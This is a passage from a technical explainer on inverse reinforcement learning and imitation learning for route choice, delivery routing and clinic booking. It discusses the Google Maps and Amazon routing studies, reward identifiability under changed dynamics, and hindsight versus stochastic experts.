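$$\pi(a\mid s)=e^{\,r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)}.$$

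Multiplying these probabilities along a route cancels every intermediate $V$ and leaves $e^{\theta\cdot f(\sigma)}/Z$, so sampling one turn at a time produces exactly the distribution over whole routes. Each training round works backwards from the destination to compute $V$, then forwards from the origin to find how often the model's routes use each road. Those frequencies give the model's feature counts, which are used to compute the gradient.

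For problems with chance events, *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the probability of a run as proportional to $q(\sigma)\,e^{R(\sigma)}$, where $R$ is the total reward and $q$ is the probability of the chance events alone. In the clinic, this would make sessions with few urgent calls seem more likely than they are, because they have high rewards, as if the receptionist could influence who calls. A later version, maximum causal entropy, replaces $V(s')$ in the recursion with its average over the possible next states. The policy then accounts for the probabilities of the chance events, but the reward doesn't change those probabilities.

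### The same model in transport research

Transport researchers derived the same formulas in a different way. In their *recursive logit* model, a driver at each junction takes the turn with the highest utility, which includes a random term for reasons the analyst can't see, such as a dislike of one roundabout. If these terms are independent and follow a type I extreme-value distribution, the probability of each turn is given by the formula above. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review by Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), lists the conditions for the match on a road network. These include that the outcome of each turn is certain, that the driver eventually arrives, and that driving in circles is not attractive. The equivalence also applies beyond road networks. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) uses it to treat IRL and the dynamic discrete choice models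 of economics as a single problem.

Maximum-entropy IRL and recursive logit differ mostly in computation and interpretation. According to *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), maximum-entropy IRL computes the values by repeating the recursion until they settle, while recursive logit solves a system of linear equations. The linear system works because the equation for $Z(s)$ above is linear in the unknown $Z$ values.

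The random term gives $V$ a concrete meaning. At the river, before the roadworks, $V=\log(e^{-5}+e^{-6})\approx-4.69$, equivalent to a guaranteed trip of 9.4 minutes. That is better than either route alone, because some drivers have private reasons to prefer the slower one and benefit from having it. An economist might use $V$ to estimate what closing a road would cost drivers. Tran and colleagues warn that a good fit isn't enough to justify this, because the weights must also measure preferences rather than, say, congestion or gaps in the GPS data.

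Both versions handle overlapping routes poorly. Suppose a new side street splits the 12-minute route into two almost identical variants. Nothing important has changed for drivers, but the formula now counts three routes, and the predicted share on the bridge falls from 73% to $1/(1+2e^{-1})\approx58\%$. This happens because the formula assumes that the random terms are independent, but a driver who dislikes one variant will probably dislike the other. Transport researchers have developed nested versions of recursive logit that let related routes share part of their randomness.

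### Inverse planning in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied these ideas to a worldwide road graph with 200 million states, using 110 million recorded routes for training. As far as its researchers knew, it was the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting.

At this scale, learning a reward has a great advantage over learning a policy. A policy written out as a table needs an entry for every combination of road segment, turn and destination, whereas a reward needs one only for every segment and turn. The company can compute the reward of each road once, store it, and answer each request with a fast route search. A learned policy would have to run again at every turn of every trip.

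Training takes the most compute because the soft recursion has to spread outwards from each destination. Shortest-path search takes much less, but a model in which everyone takes the single best route handles the noise in real trips poorly. *Receding-horizon inverse planning* combines the two approaches.

1. Under the current reward, find the best route to the destination from every segment with an ordinary shortest-path search.
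2. Starting from those values, apply the soft recursion $H$ times.
3. From points along a recorded route, simulate drivers who make $H$ random choices according to the soft policy and then follow the best route to the destination.
4. Compare the simulated road use with the recorded route and adjust the reward.

This method is close to an older one that uses only shortest paths when $H=0$, and it becomes maximum-entropy IRL when $H$ is unlimited. With $H=10$, it produced the best routes and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy version. The researchers suspect that people plan similarly, comparing nearby options and only estimating the rest of the trip.

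The reward model mattered more than the planner. The table shows the share of recorded car trips that each method matched exactly in nine metropolitan areas. For comparison, the fastest route matched 40.3%, and the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for maneuvers such as U-turns matched 42.7%.

| Planner used in training | Weighted sum of features | Neural network plus one weight per road |
|---|---|---|
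| Shortest path only | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| One soft step | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

Replacing the simple reward with the rich one adds four to five percentage points in every row. The last three planners differ by less than half a point. The study reports the receding-horizon method's lead as statistically significant, but it used a p-value threshold of 0.122, looser than the usual 0.05.

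The rich reward has up to 360 million parameters, nearly all of them weights for individual roads, so much of it isn't a preference in the everyday sense. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward that cancelled the error. That correction is useful in Nottingham but couldn't carry over to another city. The study also trained a separate reward for each region, and these did worse outside their own regions.

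Training the worldwide model took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor. The model matched the driver's exact route in about half of trips. Its accuracy was 0.496, roughly 16% higher than the hand-designed global baseline's 0.428. Exact matching is a strict test because a single different side street counts as a failure. On a more lenient measure, the overlap between predicted and actual roads, the model scored 0.721 and the baseline 0.691.

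The main results table compares the method with hand-designed costs and other kinds of IRL, but not with cloning. The paper has a strong argument against cloning, based on the computation needed to run a policy for every request, but it doesn't show whether a clone would have predicted the routes better or worse.

Tran and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a platform had selected the observed routes, so the routes may not reveal what people in general prefer. The recordings came from trips with navigation switched on. If a driver follows every instruction, the route mainly reflects the previous routing system's objective. Some of the 49.6% may therefore be agreement with Google's own earlier advice. Outsiders can't check this because privacy rules prevent Google from releasing the trips.

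Tran and colleagues searched for studies up to August 2026, and the Google study is the only industrial routing system in their table of representative evidence. Most of the newer work extends IRL from routes to daily schedules. A 2025 study by Liu and colleagues generated such schedules using a large travel survey, and in 2026 Liang and colleagues turned a policy learned from Singapore survey data into readable rules. These studies show that the models can predict behaviour in data they weren't trained on. There is much less evidence about how well they predict responses to real changes, such as a new toll.

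### From turns to whole plans

The recursion works for road trips because it depends only on the driver's current segment and destination. On a delivery round, the best next stop also depends on which stops remain. With 20 stops there are about 10 million combinations of current stop and stops already visited, and with 148 the number has 47 digits. In *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems*, Zattoni Scroccaro, van Beek and colleagues (2023) blame this growth for the poor results of IRL in a delivery competition described below.

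*Inverse optimisation* avoids the problem by treating the whole plan as one decision. It assumes the expert solved an optimisation problem with known constraints and an unknown objective. A solver handles the constraints, so the learner only has to infer the objective. This suits a firm that solves a new routing problem every morning.

Let $x$ record which links between stops a route uses, with a 1 for each link used and a 0 for the rest, and let $\theta\ge0$ hold the cost of each link. For an expert's route $\hat x$, Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues minimise a loss which, in its basic form, is

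$$\ell_\theta(\hat x)=\theta\cdot\hat x-\min_x\left[\theta\cdot x-d(x,\hat x)\right],$$

where $d$ counts the links on which the two routes differ. Without $d$, the loss would be the extra cost of the expert's route compared with the best route, and setting every cost to zero would make it vanish. Subtracting $d$ gives a discount to routes that look unlike the expert's. The loss reaches zero only if the expert's route is still the cheapest after the discount, so it has to win by a clear margin.

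Each training step solves the routing problem with the discount included, which gives a route $x^*$, and then updates the costs:

$$\theta\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\theta-\eta(\hat x-x^*)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the driver went from A to B and the solver went from A to C, the step makes A–B a little cheaper and A–C a little more expensive. Because each link is either used or not, the discount only shifts the cost of each link by one unit. An ordinary routing solver can therefore do the training as well as the final planning.

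The update closely resembles the maximum-entropy gradient, but uses the solver's single best route instead of an average over all routes. This makes the method practical for hard problems, although it produces no probabilities. In the river example, inverse optimisation would return one route for everybody and would not show that 27% choose the other. The method can still tolerate such disagreement in its training data, because it doesn't need a single set of costs that explains every example.

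### What Amazon's drivers did

In 2021, contestants in the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, run by Amazon and MIT, had to predict the order in which experienced drivers visit their stops. Amazon released 6,112 driven routes from five American metropolitan areas, with an average of 148 stops each, and kept 3,072 more for the final test. The score combines differences in the order of stops with the travel times between the stops that are out of place. A perfect match scores zero, and a random order scores about 0.915.

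Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) describe the winning approach in *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*. They first computed the fastest possible tour for 1,107 of the best routes. The drivers' tours took 12.9% longer on average, about 3 hours 24 minutes of travel compared with 3 hours 1 minute, so the drivers were evidently doing something other than minimising travel time.

Part of the explanation is that Amazon divides cities into small zones, and drivers usually finish one zone before starting the next. According to Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues, about 85% of consecutive stops are in the same zone. Drivers also visit the zones in a pattern. Zones have codes such as A-2.1D, and one driver swept back and forth, visiting 2.1D, 2.2D and 2.3D, then 2.3C, 2.2C and 2.1C. Delivery time windows had almost no influence, although a planner would expect them to matter. The drivers missed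 about as many windows as tours that ignored them.

Cook and colleagues turned these patterns into constraints. Their program starts with a tour and repeatedly tries small changes, keeping those that shorten the tour without breaking more constraints. The table shows how the score on the 1,107 routes improved as they added constraints.

| Rules so far | Score |
|---|---|
| Fastest tour, no rules | 0.070 |
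| Finish each zone before leaving it | 0.049 |
| Keep zones with similar codes together | 0.038 |
| Borrow the order of zones from one similar past route | 0.027 |
| Visit neighbouring zones in the order of their codes | 0.020 |

When the researchers gave the program the driver's actual order of zones, the score fell to 0.005. The order of the zones is therefore almost all that is hard to predict about these routes. The winning program keeps all the past routes and looks up the most similar one each time, rather than learning a cost function. Borrowing from several past routes at once did no better.

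Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues applied inverse optimisation to the same data after the competition had ended. They learned a cost for travelling between each pair of zones, separately for each depot, used a solver to find the cheapest order of zones, and then filled in the stops. In its general form the method scored 0.0535 on the 3,072 test routes, which would have placed 11th among the 48 finalists. A version adapted to the task scored 0.0302 and would have come second. (The winners' 0.020 comes from a different set of routes, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

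Much of the improvement may have come from people studying the data. The adapted version includes fixed penalties for leaving an area or jumping between distant codes, which match patterns the contestants had noticed. It also uses a different training algorithm, so the two scores don't show how much each change contributed. The teams in second and third place had done something similar by hand, multiplying the travel times between certain zones to discourage moves that drivers rarely made. Inverse optimisation offers a systematic way to combine such observations with costs learned from the log.

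Neural cloning made a smaller gain. In *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a *pointer network*, which repeatedly picks the next item from a list, to choose the next zone. Simply following its choices gave a score of 0.0417, slightly better than the fastest-tour baseline's 0.0443. An older type of network did worse than the baseline, at 0.0503.

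The pointer network's score improved to 0.0369 when the program tried every zone as the starting point, let the network complete each route, and kept the route with the shortest travel time. The best result therefore combined cloning with an explicit objective. Even then, the network picked the right first zone only 32% of the time. These scores can't be compared directly with the competition's ranking. Mo and colleagues' baseline scored much better than Cook and colleagues' 0.070, probably because it arranged whole zones instead of single stops.

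Like Google's trips, these routes are partly the work of a platform. Amazon's software proposes a tour and the driver adjusts it, but the contestants never saw the proposals. Cook and colleagues think the overall shape of the routes probably comes from Amazon's algorithms and the local deviations from the drivers. The routes' orderly progression through the zone codes supports this, since Amazon invented the codes for its own planning. If so, a contestant could score well by reconstructing Amazon's planner while learning little about parking or traffic. A company that keeps its own proposals could avoid this by training on drivers' departures from them, which are most likely to reflect what the drivers themselves know.

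## Does an inferred objective still hold when conditions change?

The usual argument for inferring an objective, made in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is that the reward still applies when the environment changes, while even a slight change is likely to make a learned policy unusable. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) links this idea to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people change their decision rules when circumstances change, so a forecaster needs to know what they are trying to achieve. But the argument applies to the expert's *true* reward, and inverse reinforcement learning may find a different one that fits the same decisions.

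### Three explanations for the same traffic

In the river example from the previous section, 73% of drivers took a 10-minute bridge route rather than a 12-minute alternative. They may have done so because they dislike delay or because they like the bridge.

| Reward | Share on the bridge at 10 minutes | Share after roadworks, at 16 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute of travel costs 0.5 | 73% | 12% |
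| The bridge is worth a fixed 1, and time doesn't matter | 73% | 73% |
| Every minute on the bridge route is worth 0.1, because of the view | 73% | 83% |

The first and third rewards predict opposite responses to the roadworks. More recorded trips, however many, would not distinguish them if travel times never varied. An analyst would probably reject the third reward for commuters, but on the basis of common sense rather than the log. If the second reward is correct, the clone's unchanged forecast of 73% is right.

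### Rewards that agree until the road changes

Choosing sensible features doesn't remove all the ambiguity if the reward can have a separate value for every decision in every state. Suppose an analyst picks any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, called its *potential*, and changes the reward of moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$\tilde r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the weight of the next step relative to the current one. This is *potential-based shaping*. On a road trip with $\gamma=1$, each potential enters once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total for a route changes only by the potential of the destination minus that of the origin. Every route between those two points changes by the same amount, so drivers' choices stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

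This carries over to new conditions only if the bonus is recalculated when a decision leads somewhere new, which a learner that has seen only one environment can't do. Suppose drivers on the bridge route turn right, reach the bridge in 4 minutes and cross it in 6. A shaped reward that counts 0 minutes for reaching the bridge and 10 for crossing it fits the log just as well. Then a diversion sends everyone who turns right to an older bridge, also 4 minutes away, with a 9-minute crossing. The trip now takes 13 minutes, and at 0.5 per minute only 38% of drivers should turn right. The shaped reward still counts 0 minutes for reaching the bridge, so it treats the trip as 9 minutes and predicts that 82% will turn right.

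Cao and colleagues worked out every reward that can explain a given policy $\pi$, assuming an expert who makes random deviations of the kind in maximum-entropy IRL. For *any* choice of values $v(s)$, the reward

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

produces exactly that policy. Here $\lambda$ is the amount of randomness and $P$ gives the transition probabilities. In a network with 1,000 road segments and three turns at the end of each, the reward has 3,000 unknown numbers. The policy supplies only 2,000 independent ones, because the three probabilities at each segment sum to one. The remaining 1,000 are free, even with unlimited data.

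Random outcomes add another ambiguity, because different rewards can have the same average. Suppose a dispatcher sends a taxi to a station where it finds a passenger half the time. A reward of 10 for finding one and 0 otherwise leads to the same decisions as a reward of 5 either way. If a rail strike leaves the station empty, the trip is worth 0 under the first reward but still 5 under the second, so a planner using the second would keep sending taxis. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when behaviour can't distinguish such rewards, the learned one isn't guaranteed to have the right optimal policies once the transition probabilities change at all. It also shows that a wide class of methods has no guarantee if the discount factor changes. Some changes may do little harm, but a good fit to the log doesn't guarantee that.

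### Learning from more than one environment

If the log also covers days with the diversion, the analyst can see that only 38% of drivers turned right and discard the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues proved more generally that if two experts have the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors, their policies can identify the reward up to an added constant. The constant is harmless if all plans have the same number of steps, but it matters on road trips because a bonus for every segment makes long routes more attractive.

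In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into one a computer can check. Each environment has its own unknown values $v$, so two environments with $|S|$ states have $2|S|$ unknowns. Both must produce the same reward for every state and option, which gives $|S||A|$ linear equations, where $|A|$ is the number of options. The reward is identifiable if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank $2|S|-1$, which leaves only the constant free. In simulations with 18 states and five options, all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments met the condition.

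Both theorems assume that the analyst knows the experts' policies and the transition probabilities exactly. The experts must also share one reward, which is doubtful for dispatchers at different firms. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single expert whose environment changes over time. An organisation's log may already cover changes like strikes and roadworks, but the expert must have had time to adapt to them.

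Operational planning often involves variables that no decision can influence, such as weather or customer demand. Rolland and colleagues prove that in such cases the full reward can't be identified, no matter how many experts the analyst observes. For example, a bonus of 100 points on every busy day doesn't affect decisions if no decision can make a day busy, so observing decisions can't reveal it. This particular ambiguity remains harmless in a new environment unless decisions start to affect demand, for example because refused patients ring again.

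A planner may not need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough. If watching an expert in the new environment would not rule out any more rewards, every reward that fits the old data gives the optimal policy there. They tested this in a grid where wind pushes the traveller around. Demonstrations from experts under four wind distributions were not enough to identify the reward, but the recovered reward still gave the optimal policy under a new distribution.

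Restricting the reward to a few features also helps. Rolland and colleagues simulated an investment problem with random productivity and could not identify an unrestricted reward from two environments. When they limited the reward to a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they could identify it exactly from the same two environments. This favours simple objectives with understandable features over rewards with a separate weight for every road, provided the features cover what the expert cares about.

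### Rewards that depend only on the state

Adversarial IRL, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, also restricts the reward, by making it depend only on the state. It resembles GAIL, but its discriminator contains both this reward and a separate term that can absorb shaping. After training, the analyst keeps the reward and discards the shaping term. The goal is a *disentangled* reward, which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as one that gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics in question.

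Cao and colleagues clarified when a single environment is enough for this. If the outcome of each decision is certain, the states must all be *linked*. Two states are linked if an earlier state can lead to either one, depending on the decision, or if a chain of such links connects them. If a van always alternates between a depot and a customer, those two states are not linked. Without discounting, an analyst could add 10 points to every depot visit and subtract 10 from every customer visit, and each round trip would still have the same total. When outcomes are uncertain, the expert must also have enough different options to influence which state comes next.

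The true reward must also depend only on the state, which is a strong assumption for many planning problems. The clinic's penalty is for a decision, refusing a caller, so the analyst would have to record the refusal as part of the next state. Cao and colleagues show how to check whether any state-only reward fits a policy. The check involves many more equations than unknowns, so there may be no such reward.

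### How different the conditions have to be

The rank condition either holds or does not. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that meeting it may be of little use when logs contain a limited number of decisions, as real logs do.

In one example, two experts in different environments both prefer state 1 to state 0. In the first environment, the next state is random whatever the expert does. In the second, one decision changes the odds very slightly. The pair meets the rank condition however slight that change is. Yet the opposite reward, a preference for state 0, explains the first expert's behavior perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. An analyst with a finite log could easily choose that reward, and it would lead to bad decisions in an environment where the expert has real control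 over the state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use *principal angles* to measure how different the environments are. Each environment has a set of reward changes that don't affect its expert's behaviour. If the angle between two such sets is small, some reward changes have almost no effect on either expert's behaviour. If the environments are different enough and the learned reward fits both experts closely enough, it will transfer to any dynamics. With a single expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in the dynamics. For a clinic, a second log from an equally quiet month adds little, because a receptionist who can accept everyone reveals almost nothing about whom she would refuse.

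### A transfer test that includes cloning

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared learned rewards with cloned policies under new dynamics. They generated artificial problems with 20 states and five options, gave each method 100 demonstrations, and tested it on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics. The table shows the worst shortfall from the expert's performance, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. The ten sets of training dynamics were about equally different from one another in one group of problems, while in the other group some were similar and some were very unusual.

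| What the method learned | Evenly different training dynamics | Unevenly different training dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, one set of dynamics | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward, one set of dynamics | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Robust imitation policy, several sets | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, all ten sets in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, most informative sets | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from only one set of dynamics, the reward did worse than the clone, even though the reward method had the advantage of planning afresh for each test problem using the new dynamics, while the clone repeated its old policy. GAIL's learned reward did worse still, with shortfalls of 26.62 and 96.06.

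Variety in the demonstrations explains much of the improvement in the first column. A robust imitation method that learned a single policy from several sets of dynamics, without replanning, came fairly close to the best rewards. In the second column, that method did no better than the reward from one set, and cycling through all ten sets beat the clone only narrowly. The learner did clearly better there when it chose which dynamics the expert should demonstrate next, based on how much it would learn about the reward.

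Unsuccessful demonstrations are sometimes the most informative. In a second test, with 100 random mazes, the learner often chose mazes whose goals were out of reach. The simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that the expert was indifferent between all the other squares. The learner did as well with 20 demonstrations chosen this way as with 100 collected by cycling through the mazes.

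The test problems were small and artificial, and the simulated experts followed the assumed model of behaviour exactly. The rewards were also not restricted to features such as travel time, so a reward inferred from a single set of dynamics probably did worse than it would in a well-designed routing model. Still, the test contradicts the claim that a reward always transfers better than a policy. It also suggests that an organisation with a planning simulator would benefit more from asking the expert to plan under several unusual conditions than from recording more ordinary days.

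### When the expert plans differently from the model

To infer a reward, the analyst has to make an assumption about how the expert turns preferences into decisions. Suppose the clinic's receptionist considers refusing an urgent patient four times as bad as refusing a routine one, but thinks only about the next ten calls. She accepts a routine patient because she sees a 10% chance of needing the opening for an urgent one, although the chance over the whole session is 50%. An analyst who assumes that she plans for the whole session will conclude that she considers an urgent refusal less than twice as bad. If urgent patients then start calling earlier, their calls will fall within the ten she considers and she will reserve openings for them, but a planner using the inferred objective will keep giving too many openings to routine patients.

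*Human irrationality* (2021) reports the same problem in a simulated grid. A short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far ahead to notice, and the learner infers that the nearby reward is almost as valuable as the larger one. The inferred rewards were far less accurate when the learner assumed the wrong kind of irrationality than when it modeled the irrationality correctly.

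A reward inferred using the wrong discount factors may still fit the experts' behaviour. In a small test problem with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found a reward that reproduced both experts' policies for every pair of discount factors it tried. About 40% of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. So observing experts with different discount factors can identify a reward only if the analyst knows each expert's discount factor or has enough experts to infer it.

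Some assumptions about how the expert makes decisions are safer than others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the assumption of a perfectly optimal expert tolerates no error, while the *Boltzmann-rational* model, in which better decisions are exponentially more likely, tolerates many kinds. For example, if the expert is noisier than the analyst assumes, the inferred reward is too small overall but can still rank the decisions correctly. The maximum causal entropy model falls in between.

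Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild errors in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. By contrast, Villin and colleagues prove that a suboptimal expert adds a loss in transfer proportional to the suboptimality. These results are compatible because the first concerns error in the reward itself and the second concerns loss in transfer. A reward can be far from the true one and still produce good plans in environments similar to those in the log.

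### Evidence from real roads

*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* tested how well an inferred objective transfers, using taxi trips in Shanghai. The model predicted routes better than the alternatives, including imitation learning, even for destinations left out of training. This is useful for a routing service, which can't collect trips to every address.

However, a new destination is a mild test of transfer. The roads still lead to the same places, so any shaping in the reward still cancels along each route. The shaped reward that failed after the diversion would pass this test. Tran and colleagues similarly conclude that success with new destinations doesn't show that a reward would hold in another city or under a new transport policy. Their review found only limited evidence on either kind of transfer. In the Google Maps study, regional rewards did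 worse outside their own regions, which is consistent with their conclusion.

Tran and colleagues explain how a reward can capture things that aren't preferences. A traveller who appears to avoid a toll road may find the toll too expensive, but may also have a school deadline, lack a suitable vehicle, not know about the road, be avoiding congestion, or have used the road during a gap in the GPS record. A flexible reward can represent any of these as a dislike of the road, even though they won't all change in the same way when the toll does. A toll also changes traffic for everyone, so even a correct reward needs a congestion model to predict the new travel times.

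A routing firm could run a more demanding test with data it already has. It could fit a reward function and a behavior-cloned policy to trips from before a long road closure, give both models the new map and travel times, and compare the routes they predict with the routes drivers took during the closure.

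## What if the expert knew more than the learner can see?

The methods described so far work best when the learner has all the information the expert's decisions depended on, but often it doesn't. A solver may have planned the day using the full list of callers, or a receptionist may have heard something on the phone that nobody wrote down.

### Solving yesterday's problem

After a booking session, an analyst can give a solver the full list of callers and ask for the cheapest set of bookings. This is one ordinary optimisation problem instead of a hundred linked decisions under uncertainty, and its solution gives the right answer for every call in the session. In the clinic study by Gawas and colleagues, solving this problem took about 0.2 seconds on average, while a stochastic solver using 30 possible futures took up to 30 seconds for a single call.

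A hindsight expert also doesn't need a forecast. The records show who called, so nobody has to estimate how likely each possible afternoon was.

### The decision that the expert never makes

Let $\omega$ stand for everything that happens after the current call. The hindsight expert's decision, $a^f(s,\omega)$, depends on both the state and the future, but the learner sees only $s$. Even with unlimited data, the log loss can teach it no more than

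$$\pi(a\mid s)=\Pr\left(a^f(s,\omega)=a \mid s\right),$$

the share of futures in which each decision turned out to be best. The clinic needs the decision with the lowest *average* cost over those futures, which can be a different one.

Suppose Dr Patel and Dr Lopez each have one opening left, and a routine patient who could see either of them is on the phone. One urgent patient will certainly call later and will be able to see only one of the doctors, with each equally likely. The table shows the resulting penalties, ignoring patients' preferences.

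| Decision now | Urgent patient needs Dr Patel | Urgent patient needs Dr Lopez | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book with Dr Patel | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Book with Dr Lopez | 0 | 200 | 100 |
| Refuse | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The hindsight expert always picks the doctor whom the urgent patient won't need, so it loses no points. Its clone learns to book with each doctor half the time, which loses 100 points on average. Refusing would lose only 50, but the expert never refuses in this situation, so collecting more logs wouldn't give the clone any refusals to imitate. Refusing can still be better when the urgent patient is more likely to need one doctor than the other. If the patient needs Dr Patel with probability $p$, the better of the two bookings loses $200\min(p,1-p)$ points on average, so refusing loses fewer points whenever $p$ is between one quarter and three quarters.

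A two-stage stochastic expert refuses because it averages the cost of each option over the possible futures before choosing. A solver that plans for each future separately and then takes a majority vote makes the same mistake as the clone, because refusing never gets a vote.

An analyst can avoid the problem by recording costs instead of decisions. For each past call, the hindsight solver would compute the session's cost under each of the three options. A model trained to predict these costs would learn 100, 100 and 50, and would refuse. Gawas and colleagues mention hindsight learning, a 2023 algorithm that estimates values from hindsight solutions and has worked in several kinds of problem. Recording costs takes more solver runs than recording decisions, and the estimates are too optimistic because each run handles all the later calls with perfect foresight.

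### The clinic-booking study

Gawas and colleagues measured how much the choice of expert matters in the clinic with four physicians and about 100 calls per session. For each expert, they simulated 4,000 sessions and trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units on the resulting 400,000 or so labelled decisions. They tested every policy on 1,000 new sessions. The solvers could stop after 30 seconds or once they had proved their answer was within 2% of the best.

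A greedy rule that books the preferred physician whenever possible incurred 3,380 penalty points per session and turned away 46.5% of urgent patients. The stochastic expert with 30 scenarios incurred 1,647 penalty points per session, and the hindsight expert incurred 1,299. The table shows how well the networks copied each kind of expert, first from demonstrations alone and then with DAgger, in which the expert labels states that the learner has reached.

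| Expert copied | Cost, cloning | Urgent patients refused, cloning | Training hours, cloning | Cost, DAgger | Training hours, DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 2,137 | 15.0% | 0.5 | 1,957 | 13.5 |
| Single forecast | 1,962 | 11.4% | 1 | 1,943 | 18.3 |
| 5 scenarios | 1,758 | 7.7% | 3.8 | 1,748 | 17.0 |
| 15 scenarios | 1,695 | 6.1% | 12.1 | 1,694 | 25.8 |
| 30 scenarios | 1,679 | 6.0% | 23.7 | 1,674 | 45.2 |

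Although the hindsight expert was the best expert, its clone was the worst copy, costing 65% more than the expert itself. The clone of the 30-scenario expert cost only 2% more than its expert. The hindsight expert also sent 47.7% of patients to a physician they hadn't asked for, compared with 26.4% for its clone. Presumably the expert was moving routine patients out of the way of particular urgent callers, as in the example. A clone can't copy that without knowing who will call.

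Solving the problem exactly mattered much less than using the right information. Letting the 30-scenario solver stop within 10% of the best answer instead of 2% raised the DAgger policy's cost from 1,674 to 1,716, still far below that of any policy learned from the hindsight expert. Tightening the limit to 1% lowered the cost by only about three points and more than doubled the training time, to 99.4 hours. Labels that took less computation were better when only a few hours were available for training. During the first three hours of DAgger training, the policy that learned from five scenarios was ahead of those that learned from 15 or 30.

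Training takes a long time, but the trained network then runs in milliseconds. By comparison, the 30-scenario expert's own evaluation took about 31 hours, with ten sessions running in parallel.

The comparison favours the stochastic experts in two ways. They drew their scenarios from the same distributions that generated the test sessions, while a real clinic would have to estimate those distributions from its records. Urgent patients also tend to call late, which makes planning ahead more useful, and Gawas and colleagues acknowledge that this may give stochastic experts a larger advantage than they would have in other problems. They leave open whether the ranking holds for larger problems such as vehicle routing.

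### Why DAgger helped only one expert

DAgger reduced the cost of policies trained to copy the hindsight expert by 8.5%, but by less than 1% for every other expert. Gawas and colleagues attribute the difference to the states in the demonstrations. A hindsight expert keeps each session within a narrow range of almost perfect diaries, so its log contains few of the diaries that a less well-informed policy will face. DAgger adds these missing examples by having the expert plan again from diaries that the learner has filled badly. The other experts make decisions without knowing the future, so their logs already contain more of the ordinary diaries.

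This also explains the jump in training time from half an hour to 13.5 hours. One solution covers the whole session while the hindsight expert is in control, but once the learner takes a different action, the solver has to plan again from each new state.

DAgger can't supply the information the learner lacks. In the example with two doctors, the expert would give the same contradictory answers however often the learner asked. Even after DAgger, the copy of the hindsight expert cost about 280 points more than the copy of the 30-scenario expert and had only roughly caught up with the copy of the single-forecast expert.

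DAgger's smaller gains, of a fraction of a percent, may come only from choosing the best of many policies. The researchers trained 400 successive policies with DAgger and kept the one that did best on a validation set, while cloning produced only one. On the other hand, the paper's settings appear to leave the expert in charge of 80% of decisions throughout training. DAgger might have helped more if the learner had been given full control, as it usually is in later rounds.

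### Hindsight plans for same-day delivery

Hindsight labels have worked well elsewhere. Baty, Jungel and colleagues (2023) used them to win a competition on same-day delivery, as they describe in *Combinatorial Optimization enriched Machine Learning to solve the Dynamic Vehicle Routing Problem*. Orders arrive during the day, and every hour a dispatcher decides which to send out and which to hold back in the hope of combining them with later orders nearby. Some orders have to leave at once to arrive on time. The dispatcher tries to minimise total driving.

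Their neural network gives each waiting order a prize. A routing program then chooses which orders to deliver, and in what sequence, to maximize total prizes minus driving cost. The researchers trained the network so that the routing program's choices matched hindsight plans. In the tests, a rule that immediately dispatched every order cost 21% more than the hindsight benchmark.

| Policy | Cost above hindsight benchmark | Time allowed per decision |
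|---|---|---|
| Plan for one sampled future | 7.12% | 10 minutes |
| Plan for nine sampled futures and vote | 6.97% | 90 minutes |
| Network trained on hindsight plans | 5.15% | 1.5 minutes |

Baty and colleagues call this surprising, since the usual view is that imitating a planner with perfect foresight generalises badly. But the result is compatible with the clinic study, because none of the alternatives compared each option's average cost across futures, as the clinic's stochastic experts did. The strongest alternative planned for each future separately and took a vote, the procedure that fails in the example with two doctors.

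Mistakes probably also do less harm in delivery. The number of vehicles was unlimited and every order had to go out eventually, so sending an order too early wastes some driving but doesn't take a place that a later customer needs. The details of the future seem to matter less too, because planning for a single random future did almost as well as planning for nine.

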